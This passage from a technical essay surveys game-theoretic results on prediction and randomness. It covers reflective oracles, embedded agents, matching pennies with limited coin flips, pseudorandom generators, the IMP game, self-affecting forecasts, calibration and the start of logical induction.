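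Wyeth and colleagues prove this with a contrary strategy. In round t, it queries the oracle about whether program Tₜ, given the history so far, prints 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. If strategy 500 in the set is deterministic, for example, the contrary strategy is certain to take the other action in round 500, so strategy 500 takes an action to which the contrary strategy gives probability 0. The same happens to every deterministic strategy in the set, in the round that matches its number, so none of them meets the purity condition.

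The contrary strategy is also on the list. In the round that matches its own number, it behaves like the contrary program M from the third section, so the oracle answers at random.

Nachbar defended purity by arguing that a strategy becomes simpler without its coin flips. This argument doesn't apply to the oracle's random answers. A program would have to recognise ties to replace those answers with a fixed rule, such as showing heads in every tie, and the oracle gives it no reliable way to do so. Nachbar's proof still shows that no deterministic strategy in the set is a best response to the dominant belief in matching pennies.

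Foster and Young's theorem needs a different answer, because it doesn't depend on which strategies the players consider possible. Foster and Young draw the payoffs from a continuous range, so an exact tie has probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set is countable, so the payoffs cannot shift by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the oracle completes the programs that don't halt, and that how it completes them can change the mixture enough to make the values of two actions in matching pennies exactly equal.

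The second point explains how ties can occur, but it does not weaken Foster and Young's theorem. Once the oracle and the prior are fixed, the dominant rule is an ordinary forecasting rule that their theorem covers. It makes one forecast for each possible history, so its forecasts form a countable list. The oracle's consistency ensures that this list contains the exact forecasts at which players with computable payoffs become indifferent. If a player's payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the forecast that would make the player indifferent is almost certainly missing from the list. Both theorems are therefore true, and the games covered by Wyeth and colleagues are among the probability-zero exceptions that Foster and Young allow.

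These exceptions still matter for players who are programs. A program's payoffs must appear in its text or be calculated from it, so they are computable. Suppose the prior weights halve with each extra bit of program text. Each extra decimal digit in a player's payoffs then divides the weight of his program by about 10, which raises the limit on his opponent's total forecasting error by about 2.3, so 100 arbitrary digits raise it by about 230. With infinitely many random digits there is no limit, and Foster and Young's theorem applies.

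### Doubts about the shared oracle

The results assume that all players use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical but find it hard to justify for human players. They think it is more reasonable for a single agent that predicts both itself and its environment. They also speculate that it might apply to members of the same culture or to the parts of one mind.

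For every strategy, however uncomputable, some reflective oracle makes it available to programs. A player with one oracle may therefore use a strategy that is missing from the list of a player with a different oracle. Every player's list includes the computable strategies, but these are not enough, because the players' best responses use the oracle and may not be computable.

Kusum has since shown that a dominant forecaster can learn some patterns even in sources outside its set. In one example, every second action in a sequence repeats the one before, while the remaining actions follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn the repetition, but the dominant forecaster with a reflective oracle always learns it.

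To prove this, Kusum constructs a comparison forecaster that follows the rule where it applies and copies the dominant forecaster everywhere else. Any program that uses the dominant forecaster's predictions in this way is also in the set, so the dominant forecaster can do only a limited amount worse in total than the comparison forecaster. Since the two differ only where the rule applies, the dominant forecaster's predictions there must converge to the right answer. A player could therefore learn a computable habit of an opponent who uses another oracle, but may never learn the rest of the opponent's strategy, so convergence to equilibrium doesn't follow.

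Kusum also constructs a dominant forecaster whose predictions are enough to compute every strategy in the set. The players could therefore share one forecaster instead of an oracle that answers questions about all programs. The forecaster is simpler to describe, but this still does not explain why all the players would have the same one.

Another difficulty is that the strategies are at best limit-computable. Leike and colleagues conclude that their solution allows computable approximations, but a player who must act before the next round cannot tell whether the current approximation is good enough.

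Nachbar's theorem shows that no stopping rule can fix this for Bayesian players in matching pennies. Suppose a program always stopped in time and came close enough to the right probabilities after every history. Its strategy would be a computable ε-best response to the dominant belief, which can learn to predict every computable strategy. The theorem rules this out for small ε, so any program that plays in place of the ideal player must fall substantially short of the best response after some histories.

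### Players who predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Google researchers and colleagues published in November 2025, extends this approach to embedded agents, which predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent's own strategy. The agent follows a form of evidential decision theory, treating each action it considers as evidence about which universe it is in, and therefore about what the others are doing at the same moment. The players in the third section follow causal decision theory, which keeps the probabilities of the others' actions fixed when a player compares its own.

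The difference matters when agents may be alike. Suppose two embedded agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both agents care only about the current round. Each assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to the other being its exact copy. Otherwise, it treats the other's strategy as an independent draw from the same distribution over deterministic strategies.

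Let β be the probability an agent currently assigns to the other being a copy of it. If the other cooperates with probability c, the agent's expected payoff is 2c for cooperating and 1 + 2c for defecting. A causal reasoner therefore always gains 1 by defecting. For the embedded agent, however, c is higher by β if it cooperates than if it defects, because a copy would make the same choice. Its expected payoff is then 2β − 1 higher for cooperating than for defecting, so it cooperates when β is above 1/2.

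At first β is 0.1, so both agents defect. Each round in which they act alike makes it more likely that they are copies, since independent strategies would sometimes differ. Once the prior probability that a strategy would defect in every round so far falls below 1/9, β passes 1/2 and both agents cooperate from then on. If their prior gives always defecting a probability of 1/9 or more, β never passes 1/2 and they always defect.

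Permanent cooperation of this kind is not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent would get 3 by defecting if the other's strategy stayed the same. The paper calls it a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict actual play. Each agent may believe that if it defected, the other would too, and nothing contradicts this belief because neither defects.

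The paper proves that in repeated games with known payoffs, embedded agents eventually come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if their beliefs have a grain of truth and give every possible history a positive probability. If the agents treat their own strategies as independent of everyone else's, the result reduces to Kalai and Lehrer's convergence to Nash equilibrium. The paper argues that Occam's razor favours treating the strategies as linked, because a universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. A causal decision theorist can grant this and still object that an agent's choice does not change what its copy does.

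The agents can satisfy the grain-of-truth condition by using either an ordinary reflective oracle or the paper's alternative, the reflective universal inductor mentioned in the third section. The inductor answers questions about the forecasts of a single mixture of all programs that use it, rather than about every program. Each program has to fix a limit on its queries before it prints the next symbol, so agents that use the inductor can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

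Subjective embedded equilibrium is a much weaker requirement than Nash equilibrium. It even allows both players to choose definite actions in a single round of matching pennies. Suppose both show heads, so that player 2 loses, and player 2 believes that if she had shown tails, player 1 would have too. She then expects to lose either way, so heads is a best response to her beliefs. Both players predict each other's actions correctly, but player 2 never tests her belief about what would happen if she showed tails.

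In games with unknown payoffs, the requirement excludes almost nothing. The paper proves that any set of deterministic strategies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs, such as the fear of permanent punishment in the example above. The same holds for ordinary Bayesian players if an equilibrium only requires best responses to beliefs that actual play never contradicts. Thompson sampling overcomes such fears in ordinary players, but the paper leaves extending it to embedded agents for future work.

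## Repeated matching pennies with few random bits

The players in earlier sections could randomise as often as they liked, by flipping coins or consulting an oracle. In *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, Budinich and Fortnow (2011) treat coin flips as a scarce resource. Two players play matching pennies for n rounds, win or lose 1 in each, and care about their average payoff per round. Whether they can reach an equilibrium in which each flips fewer than n coins depends on how much computing time they have.

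In an exact equilibrium, both players must flip a fair coin in every round, because an opponent could exploit a bias in any one round and flip coins in all the others. Over n rounds, each player therefore needs n random bits, each the result of one fair coin flip.

### Two coins for three rounds

Suppose player 2 can flip a coin only twice for three rounds, and player 1 knows her program but not the results of her flips. She plays the first result in round 1 and the second in round 2. In round 3 she plays heads if the two results matched and tails if they differed. Her four equally likely sequences are HHH, HTT, THT and TTH.

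In each round player 2 shows heads half the time, and her actions in any two rounds are independent. But after two rounds player 1 knows how both coins landed, so he wins the third round for certain, and his expected payoff is 1/3 per round on average.

No other program does better for her, and some do worse. Suppose her four sequences are HHH, HHT, HTH and THH. Player 1 starts with heads and wins round 1 with probability 3/4, for an expected payoff of 1/2. If she shows tails in round 1, he knows the rest of her sequence. If she shows heads, he shows heads again and wins round 2 with probability 2/3. His expected payoff is 1/2 in each of the three rounds.

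Player 1's general method is to list all the coin results that fit what player 2 has shown so far and show the side that most of those results lead to next. Budinich and Fortnow prove that if player 2 has at most (1 − γ)n coins, this counting strategy earns player 1 an average payoff of at least γ.

The proof uses a score equal to player 1's total winnings minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of coin results still possible. Suppose a share p of these results leads player 2 to play the more common side. Player 1 then expects to win 2p − 1 in the next round. Seeing player 2's action can also rule out some results, which lowers the logarithm by −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) on average. For every p from 1/2 to 1, the two amounts add up to at least 1. The score starts at −(1 − γ)n and rises by at least 1 per round on average, so after n rounds it averages at least γn. The logarithm is never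 negative, so player 1's winnings are at least as large as the score. With two coins and three rounds, for example, the score starts at −2 and ends at 1 or more on average.

The counting strategy requires no coin flips, so a player with too few coins can also use it. If either player has fewer than n coins, no exact equilibrium exists, because the average payoffs the two players can secure against each other would add up to more than 0.

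An approximate equilibrium is still possible. Players with (1 − γ)n coins each can flip one per round until they run out. After that, player 1 always shows heads and player 2 alternates between heads and tails. In a game of 1,000 rounds with 900 coins each, either player could win all of the last 100 rounds by changing strategy, which would raise his average payoff by 0.1. These strategies therefore form a 0.1-Nash equilibrium, and Budinich and Fortnow prove that players with 900 coins each cannot get closer to an exact equilibrium.

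If the game never ends but the players discount later rounds, a fixed number of random bits is enough for an approximate equilibrium. With a discount factor of 0.9, 45 bits per player are enough for a 0.01-Nash equilibrium, because the rounds after the 45th carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight.

### Games that need fewer coins

In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) extend the result to all two-player zero-sum games. They measure randomness by entropy, which counts a fair coin flip as one bit and a flip of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time as about 0.47 bits. If a player needs at least β bits in every equilibrium of a single round, he needs at least nβ bits in every equilibrium of n rounds. The theorem also covers other games in which no equilibrium gives anyone more than his threat point, the payoff the others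 can hold him to.

In many other games, threats can replace most of the randomness. One example is matching pennies with two added actions, cooperate and punish. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If one cooperates while the other shows heads or tails, the cooperator gets −3 and the other gets 6. A player whose opponent punishes gets at most −3. In a single round, the only equilibrium is still for both players to choose heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, which gives each player 0 on average.

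In the repeated game, both players can cooperate until the last round and then flip one coin each. A player who shows heads or tails earlier gains 3, but the opponent then punishes him in every remaining round, and he loses at least 3. One coin each is therefore enough, however long the game lasts. Hubáček and colleagues prove that the number of random bits need not grow with the number of rounds n whenever each player has some single-round equilibrium that gives him more than his threat point.

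### Random-looking bits from a short seed

The counting strategy is very slow. If player 2 has 100 coins, they can fall in about 10³⁰ ways, and player 1 must work out what player 2's program would do in each case. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also study players limited to polynomial time. They model each player as a family of circuits (networks of logic gates), with one circuit for each n. The number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

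Such players can use a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that stretches a few random bits, called the seed, into a much longer sequence. No polynomial-size circuit can distinguish this sequence from fair coin flips, except with a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every c. In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that this property is equivalent to unpredictability, which means that a polynomial-size circuit that sees the beginning of the sequence can guess the next bit with a probability only negligibly above 1/2.

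Generators depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a common candidate, because it is fast, but nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. Formally, a polynomial-time program computes f(x) from x, but when x is random, no polynomial-size circuit given f(x) can find x, or any other input with the same output, with more than negligible probability. In 1999 Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. If they exist, the seed can be as short as n^δ bits for any δ above 0. With δ = 1/2, a million rounds would take 1,000 random bits, although the guarantee applies only once n is large enough.

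Budinich and Fortnow's main theorem about polynomial-time players is that one-way functions are necessary and sufficient for approximate equilibria with few coin flips. If one-way functions exist, then for any positive δ and k and all large enough n, the game has an n⁻ᵏ-Nash equilibrium in which each player flips at most n^δ coins. If they do not exist, the game has no approximate equilibria of this quality with so few coins.

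In the equilibrium, each player runs a generator on a private seed and plays the resulting bits. Suppose player 1 had a polynomial-time strategy whose average payoff against player 2's generator was noticeably more than 0. He would then win some round more than half the time. One could test any sequence of n bits by letting his strategy play against it and checking whether he wins that round. He would win exactly half the time against real coin flips but more often against the generator, so the test would tell the two apart. This contradicts the definition of a generator.

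Player 2's strategy can be a short program that player 1 has read and has time to run, so that he lacks only the seed. Her earlier actions nevertheless almost completely determine her later ones. With 1,000 random bits and a million rounds, the entropy of all her actions is at most 1,000 bits. Each round in which the true probability of heads, given her earlier actions, lies between 0.11 and 0.89 adds about half a bit or more, so on average there can be only about 2,000 such rounds. In all the others, a predictor with unlimited time would be at least 89 per cent sure of her next action, while a predictor with polynomial time can do hardly better than guess.

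A generator works against all polynomial-time predictors at once, including those that need far more time than the generator. The program D in the first section, by contrast, defeats a predictor by running it and doing the opposite.

### From a predictor to a profitable deviation

Hubáček and colleagues give a detailed proof of the other direction, that the equilibrium does not exist if one-way functions do not exist. The proof applies even if player 2 has n − 1 coins, one too few.

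Suppose player 1 flips a fair coin in every round while player 2 follows her strategy. A polynomial-time program then produces the 2n-bit record of both players' actions from at most 2n − 1 random bits. If one-way functions do not exist, this program cannot be a pseudorandom generator. Some polynomial-time predictor can therefore read the record bit by bit, stop at a point of its choice and guess the next bit with a probability noticeably above 1/2. It cannot predict player 1's coin flips better than chance, so its advantage must come from predicting player 2's actions.

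Player 1 can turn this predictor into a strategy. He flips coins and feeds the record to the predictor until it produces a guess about player 2's next action. He shows the side it predicts, then goes back to flipping coins. If the guess is right with probability 0.6, he expects to win 0.2 in that round and 0 in all the others, which is an average of 0.002 per round over 100 rounds. He does not need extra coins, because some fixed sequence of flips does at least as well as random flips do on average, and that sequence can be built into his circuit.

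If player 1 was averaging about 0 or less, he gains by switching to this strategy. If he was averaging noticeably more than 0, player 2 can gain by switching to a strategy that raises her average to about 0. In either case, the players were not in equilibrium.

The gain may be tiny, since "noticeable" only means at least 1/nᶜ for some fixed c. The argument therefore rules out equilibria in which ε is smaller than every such amount, but not necessarily a 0.01-Nash equilibrium. A player with unlimited time can win a fixed amount per round from an opponent who has, say, half the coins she needs. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time player could always do the same if one-way functions do not exist.

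They also prove a version for every two-player zero-sum game in which neither player has a weakly dominant action. It assumes that no function is hard to invert on infinitely many input lengths, and that the number of coins the opponent can flip grows more slowly than n. The proof uses an algorithm by Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum that treats the results of the opponent's coin flips as a secret and learns to predict her after a number of rounds proportional to the number of coins. With so few coins, it learns to do so before the game ends.

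### More time and fewer coins

In the equilibrium with generators, both players may use any polynomial amount of time. Budinich and Fortnow show that if one player's time has a fixed limit nᵏ, a number of coin flips proportional to log n is enough for the other. The time-limited player still uses up to n^δ coin flips, and k must be large enough for him to run his own generator.

The player with fewer coins needs more time than her opponent. If she has 3 log₂ n coins, they can fall in only n³ ways, so an opponent who could run her program on every outcome could use the counting strategy. For n = 1,000, this means about 30 coins and a billion outcomes. Besides the existence of one-way functions, the theorem assumes that some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size.

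### Recent attacks on cryptography

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P is different from NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Cryptography relies on similar unproved assumptions. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warns that AI might break the assumptions behind public-key encryption, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

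On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and said the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic had also published quantum algorithms for problems about module lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of those standards. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that these algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

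These discoveries do not settle whether one-way functions exist. An attack on one function shows only that this function is not one-way, and the players could build their generators from another. Ruling out all one-way functions would require a fast way to invert every function computable in polynomial time. Breaking all public-key encryption would not rule them out either, because as far as anyone knows, public-key encryption requires more than a one-way function. The lattice algorithms also need a quantum computer, while Budinich and Fortnow's players are ordinary circuits. In a game between two actual programs, however, a new attack could matter a great deal, because player 1 may be able to predict player 2 if he learns to invert the function behind her generator.

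### Drawing a whole program at random

In the IMP (iterated matching pennies) game, the players randomise only once, before an endless series of rounds. *The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) develops it from an informal argument by Michael Scriven, who in 1965 used a contest between a predictor and an avoider to argue that human behaviour is inherently unpredictable. Each player randomly draws a deterministic program, which then plays every round using only the record of which past rounds were matches. The copier tries to match, the evader tries to differ, and each player's payoff is essentially the long-run share of rounds he wins.

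To reproduce the usual equilibrium, each player would have to draw an infinite sequence of heads and tails, with all sequences equally likely. Brand and Dowe point out that no program can make this draw, which is a choice among uncountably many sequences, and that no deterministic program can play an arbitrary sequence once it has been drawn, because there are only countably many programs. A program with a coin avoids both problems by flipping it in each round, but it needs an unlimited supply of random bits.

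Brand and Dowe allow the draw itself to be uncomputable, provided that it always selects a program. If all the programs must halt in every round, the game has no Nash equilibrium. Since there are only countably many programs, some finite list of them covers, say, 99 per cent of the evader's probability. The copier can use a program that contains this list. It plays what the first program on the list would play, and moves on to the next after each mistake. If the evader's program is on the list, the copier makes only finitely many mistakes and wins every later round, so his expected payoff is at least 0.99. The evader can likewise use a list of the copier's programs and play the opposite of what they predict. In an equilibrium both players would therefore get at least 0.99, which is impossible because their payoffs add up to 1.

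The shortage of random bits arises here again, because choosing a program from a list of 1,024 takes only ten bits, and the game has infinitely many rounds.

The result changes if programs may run for ever and the rules count a program that never answers as having shown 0. The copier then has a single program that wins all but finitely many rounds against any opponent. This program numbers all programs and simulates the one whose number equals the count of its own mistakes so far. If the simulated program runs for ever, so does the copier's, and both count as 0. Rubinstein's copying program in the first section succeeded for the same reason when both players had the same default action. The evader has no such program, because he would have to show 1 whenever the copier's program never answers. The game now has equilibria, since the evader loses in the long run whatever he does. However, a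 referee would have to detect programs that never answer, which no program can always do.

Coins can also help a copier when the opponent follows a fixed sequence. Suppose the opponent shows 0 in each round if a particular program halts, and 1 if it never does. The copier can run such a program in one round and find out later from the record whether it halted. In ten rounds he can determine how many of the programs for the next 1,023 rounds halt. He then runs all 1,023 programs until that many have halted, and knows that the rest never will.

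The record shows only matches, so he must already know what the opponent showed in those ten rounds to read his own answers from it. He guesses the first ten actions by flipping coins, and tries again as often as necessary. Brand and Dowe prove that a copier who flips coins can, with probability 1, learn to match any sequence of this kind in almost all rounds. No deterministic copier can do this, because for each one some fixed sequence of the same kind differs from its action in every round.

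## Forecasts that change the event they forecast

Unlike a player forecasting an opponent, who usually keeps the forecast private, economists and pollsters publish theirs, so the people they describe can read a forecast and act differently because of it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to a 1928 book in which Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing one can make it false. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a 1954 paper on election polls, replied that a published forecast can be right even though people react to it.

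### Voters who read the polls

Suppose a candidate would win 62 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Once a newspaper publishes one, each percentage point it gives her above 50 costs her half a point, because some of her supporters decide that she is safe and stay at home. If P is the published share, her actual share is

R(P) = 0.62 − 0.5(P − 0.5) = 0.87 − 0.5P.

A newspaper that publishes 62 per cent will be wrong, because she then gets 56. If it publishes 58 per cent, she gets 58.

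A correct forecast is a value of P for which R(P) = P. Vote shares lie between 0 and 1, so the graph of R starts on or above the diagonal at P = 0 and ends on or below it at P = 1. If R is continuous, the graph must meet the diagonal. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Nash's proof used Kakutani's generalisation of that theorem.

If the voters' reaction jumps, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose that if the published share is at most 55 per cent, all the candidate's supporters vote and she gets 60. If it is higher, many stay at home and she gets 50. These are the only possible results, but a forecast of 50 produces 60 and a forecast of 60 produces 50, so no forecast is correct. R jumps across the diagonal at 55 per cent, just as program D in the first section did at 1/2. Perdomo points out that such thresholds are common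 in practice. For example, school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed number.

Each voter's decision is also a jump, since he either votes or stays at home. But if a million voters each change their minds at a different forecast, the result changes by only one vote at a time, and some forecast is right to within about one vote. The problem is serious when many people react at the same threshold.

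Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster would need to know the whole function R to find it, including how far people believe what he publishes. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets with uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

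More than one forecast may also be correct. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a busy road, from people who do the same, such as depositors in a bank run. A forecast that everyone will withdraw comes true if depositors believe it, and so does a forecast that nobody will. The forecaster then selects the outcome, as the shared oracle did in the Battle of the Sexes.

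### Calibration

A forecaster can also publish probabilities. Only a long record can refute a forecast of a 30 per cent chance of rain, since the forecast allows for either rain or sunshine on any one day. A forecaster is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days to which he gave a 30 per cent chance, and likewise for every other forecast he uses. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, measure his errors by a calibration score, which is the average over all days of the difference between the day's forecast and the frequency of rain on all days with the same forecast.

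The statisticians Dawid and Oakes showed in 1985 that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. For any rule that turns the past record into a forecast, there is a sequence in which it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50 per cent. In that sequence, it rains on every day with a forecast of 30 per cent, an error of 70 percentage points, and on no day with a forecast of 60 per cent, an error of 60 points. Every forecast is off by at least 50 points, so the calibration score never falls below 1/2. This is the same diagonal argument used for programs, and it also applies to uncomputable rules.

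In 1998 Dean Foster, who also co-authored the impossibility theorem in the sixth section, and Rakesh Vohra solved this problem by having the forecaster draw his forecast at random after nature has settled the weather. Nature's choice may depend on the whole record and the probabilities of the draw, but not on its result. Foster and Vohra proved that the forecaster can then guarantee calibration, whatever nature chooses.

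In Foster and Hart's simple method, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10 per cent, from 0 to 100, and keeps a separate record for each. Suppose it has rained on 36 per cent of the days with a forecast of 30, which is 6 points too many, and on 38 per cent of the days with a forecast of 40, which is 2 points too few. The forecaster then chooses 30 with probability 1/4 and 40 with probability 3/4, which makes the expected past error of the chosen forecast 1/4 × 6 − 3/4 × 2 = 0. Rain would make the record for 30 worse and the record for 40 better, and a dry day would do the reverse, but in either case the two effects nearly cancel in expectation.

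Two such neighbours always exist unless some forecast has no error, in which case he uses that one. It cannot rain too rarely on days with a forecast of 0 or too often on days with a forecast of 100, so the error must change sign somewhere in between. In the long run, this method keeps the expected calibration score at or below 0.05, or 0.005 with steps of 1 point instead of 10. When there are more than two possible outcomes, Foster and Hart use von Neumann's minimax theorem to find the probabilities, treating the forecaster and nature as opponents in a zero-sum game.

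### Calibrated and useless

Calibration does not guarantee an accurate forecast for any single day. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always gives a 50 per cent chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, although anyone who notices the pattern can predict every day correctly. Foster and Hart call their method "backcasting" because it only balances past errors and contains no theory of the weather.

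The same is true of the candidate whose supporters react at 55 per cent. In a series of such elections, a newspaper could publish either 55 per cent or a figure just above it, choosing at random each time. She would get 60 per cent of the vote half the time and 50 per cent the other half. The average result would match the average forecast, but each forecast would be wrong by about 5 points.

Perdomo shows that a forecaster can find random forecasts of this kind without knowing how people react. The forecaster takes any procedure that remains calibrated against every possible sequence and runs it for n rounds while people respond to its forecasts. For each later forecast, he picks at random one of the n forecasting rules the procedure used. The errors of these forecasts average out, up to an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even within groups of people and ranges of forecasts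 chosen in advance. This holds however abruptly people's reactions change with the forecast. The method largely answers Palacio-Vera's objection that the forecaster must know R, provided that he can forecast similar events many times and R stays the same over time.

Perdomo also gives an example in which these forecasts are as inaccurate as possible. An event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is at most 1/2, and with probability p − 0.01 if it is higher. No fixed forecast is exactly right, but a random choice between 1/2 and a number just above it is right on average. The event then happens about half the time, and the mean squared error is about 0.25, the largest possible here. If the forecaster always published 0 instead, the event would happen 1 per cent of the time and the error would be 0.01. He would be slightly miscalibrated but much more accurate, because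 his forecast would nearly prevent the event. A forecaster paid for accuracy therefore has a reason to influence what happens, whether or not anyone wants the result.

### Best responses to calibrated forecasts

In 1997 Foster and Vohra studied repeated games in which each player makes calibrated forecasts of the others' actions and plays a best response to those forecasts. They proved that the long-run frequencies of the players' combinations of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

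A correlated equilibrium uses a mediator, who draws a combination of actions from a distribution that all the players know. As *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) describes, the mediator privately recommends to each player his own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from his recommendation while the others follow theirs. In the Battle of the Sexes, a mediator can flip a coin to recommend either that both players play a or that both play b. A player told to play a knows that the other was told the same, so he follows the recommendation. Each player gets 1.5 on average, compared with 2/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

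Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which one player's recommendation carries no information about another's. Some correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria, because Nash equilibrium requires the players to randomise independently, and two players who do so cannot both choose a half the time and both choose b the other half.

Calibrated players reach such a distribution without a mediator. Whenever player 1 forecasts that player 2 will show heads with probability 0.6, he gives the same best response. By calibration, player 2 shows heads in about 60 per cent of these rounds, so player 1's action is nearly the best one against what happened. The same holds for his other forecasts. Across all the rounds in which he played a particular action, that action was therefore nearly the best against player 2's average behaviour in those rounds. This is the condition for a correlated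 equilibrium, with the players' own past actions in place of the mediator's recommendations.

In matching pennies, the condition completely determines the frequencies. Let HT denote the frequency with which player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails, and similarly for HH, TH and TT. Player 1 wants to match, so HH must be at least HT. Otherwise he would have done better by showing tails every time he showed heads. Player 2 wants to differ, so HT must be at least TT. By the same reasoning, TT is at least TH, and TH is at least HH. These inequalities form a cycle, so all four frequencies are equal to 1/4.

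These are the frequencies of two fair coins, but the theorem does not describe how the players choose in any particular round. Foster and Young's impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to forecasts that approach the opponent's actual probabilities as the game goes on, and a calibrated forecast can be far from them in every round. The players also need not randomise between equally good actions, because each draws his forecast at random, and a draw just above 1/2 leads to a different action from a draw just below it.

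### A forecast that everyone knows in advance

The calibration score treats forecasts of 29.99 and 30.01 per cent as completely different. In an example from Foster and Hart's *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2018), a forecaster gives a 30.01 per cent chance of rain on 200 days, of which 10 are rainy, and a 29.99 per cent chance on 100 days, of which 80 are rainy. It rains on 5 per cent of the days in the first group and 80 per cent in the second, so the forecaster is badly calibrated. But all 300 forecasts are close to 30 per cent, and it rains on exactly 30 per cent of the days (90 of 300).

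Smooth calibration pools nearby forecasts before comparing them with the weather, giving less weight to those further away. Sham Kakade and Foster introduced a similar notion, weak calibration, in 2004. In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart define continuous calibration, which implies both and is easier to prove.

The forecaster does not have to randomise if nearby forecasts are grouped together when calibration is measured. Suppose again that it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50 per cent. He can forecast 50.01 per cent on odd days and 49.99 per cent on even days. Odd days are then dry and even days wet, so it rains half the time, and every forecast is close to 50 per cent. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic procedure can guarantee smooth calibration against every opponent, including one who learns each forecast before acting. Their procedure stores only a fixed number of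 past rounds.

For yes-or-no events, Perdomo describes an algorithm that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. For each possible forecast, it adds up the past errors, giving more weight to those made at similar forecasts. If the total is positive even for a forecast of 1, events have happened more often than forecast, and the algorithm forecasts 1. If the total is negative even for a forecast of 0, it forecasts 0. Otherwise, because the total changes continuously with the forecast, it is zero somewhere between 0 and 1, and repeatedly halving the interval finds that point as precisely as necessary. The weighted past errors cancel at that forecast, so the next event cannot add to an existing bias. The randomised method needed two neighbouring forecasts because its errors could jump from positive to negative between them.

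A procedure of this kind can also find the correct election forecast when voters react continuously. Foster and Hart show that if the outcome is always the same continuous function of the forecast, most of the forecasts are close to a fixed point of that function. The forecaster can learn this from the results of many similar elections without knowing the function. Finding such points is hard in general when many quantities are involved, and Foster and Hart relate the difficulty to the class PPAD from the second section.

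In games, the result is stronger than correlated equilibrium. All players run the same deterministic procedure, which forecasts a mixed strategy for each player. Each player plays a response that varies continuously with the forecast and is within ε of the best, like the smoothed best responses in the sixth section. Foster and Hart prove that for every ε′ greater than ε, with probability 1, the share of rounds in which the players' mixed strategies form an ε′-Nash equilibrium tends to 1.

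In the proof, the players respond to a forecast c with a combination of mixed strategies g(c). In rounds where the forecast is near c, their strategies are near g(c), so the frequencies of their actions are also near g(c). Calibration requires these frequencies to be near c, so c and g(c) are close in almost all rounds. The players are then responding almost optimally to a forecast that nearly matches their own strategies, so those strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

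In matching pennies, the forecast is therefore almost always near 1/2 for both players, and each flips his own coin to choose a side. Both can calculate the forecast before the round begins, and it remains accurate because it gives only the probabilities. An ordinary program can thus predict the players' strategies, and each player needs to know only his own payoffs. However, the players must give up exact best responses, which would jump from one side to the other at 1/2.

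The players also need a common forecast. If each used a separate procedure, the forecasts for different players would no longer be consistent, and the proof would fail. Foster and Hart suggest that a central statistical office could supply the forecast. They relate this to a general rule that some coordination is needed either in the equilibrium, as with the mediator's recommendations, or in the process that leads to it. The players in the third section likewise shared an oracle, but it was uncomputable.

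A shared plan can make the forecasts unnecessary. Foster and Hart describe players who agree beforehand on a list of strategy combinations and try them one by one. Each player takes a particular action to signal when his own part is within ε of a best response. When all of them signal at once, they keep that combination forever. The method is slow, but it also reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium.

### A market in logical sentences

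Forecasts can concern mathematical facts, including what a given program will do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises the probabilities each day. The paper treats the probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 1/2. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another.

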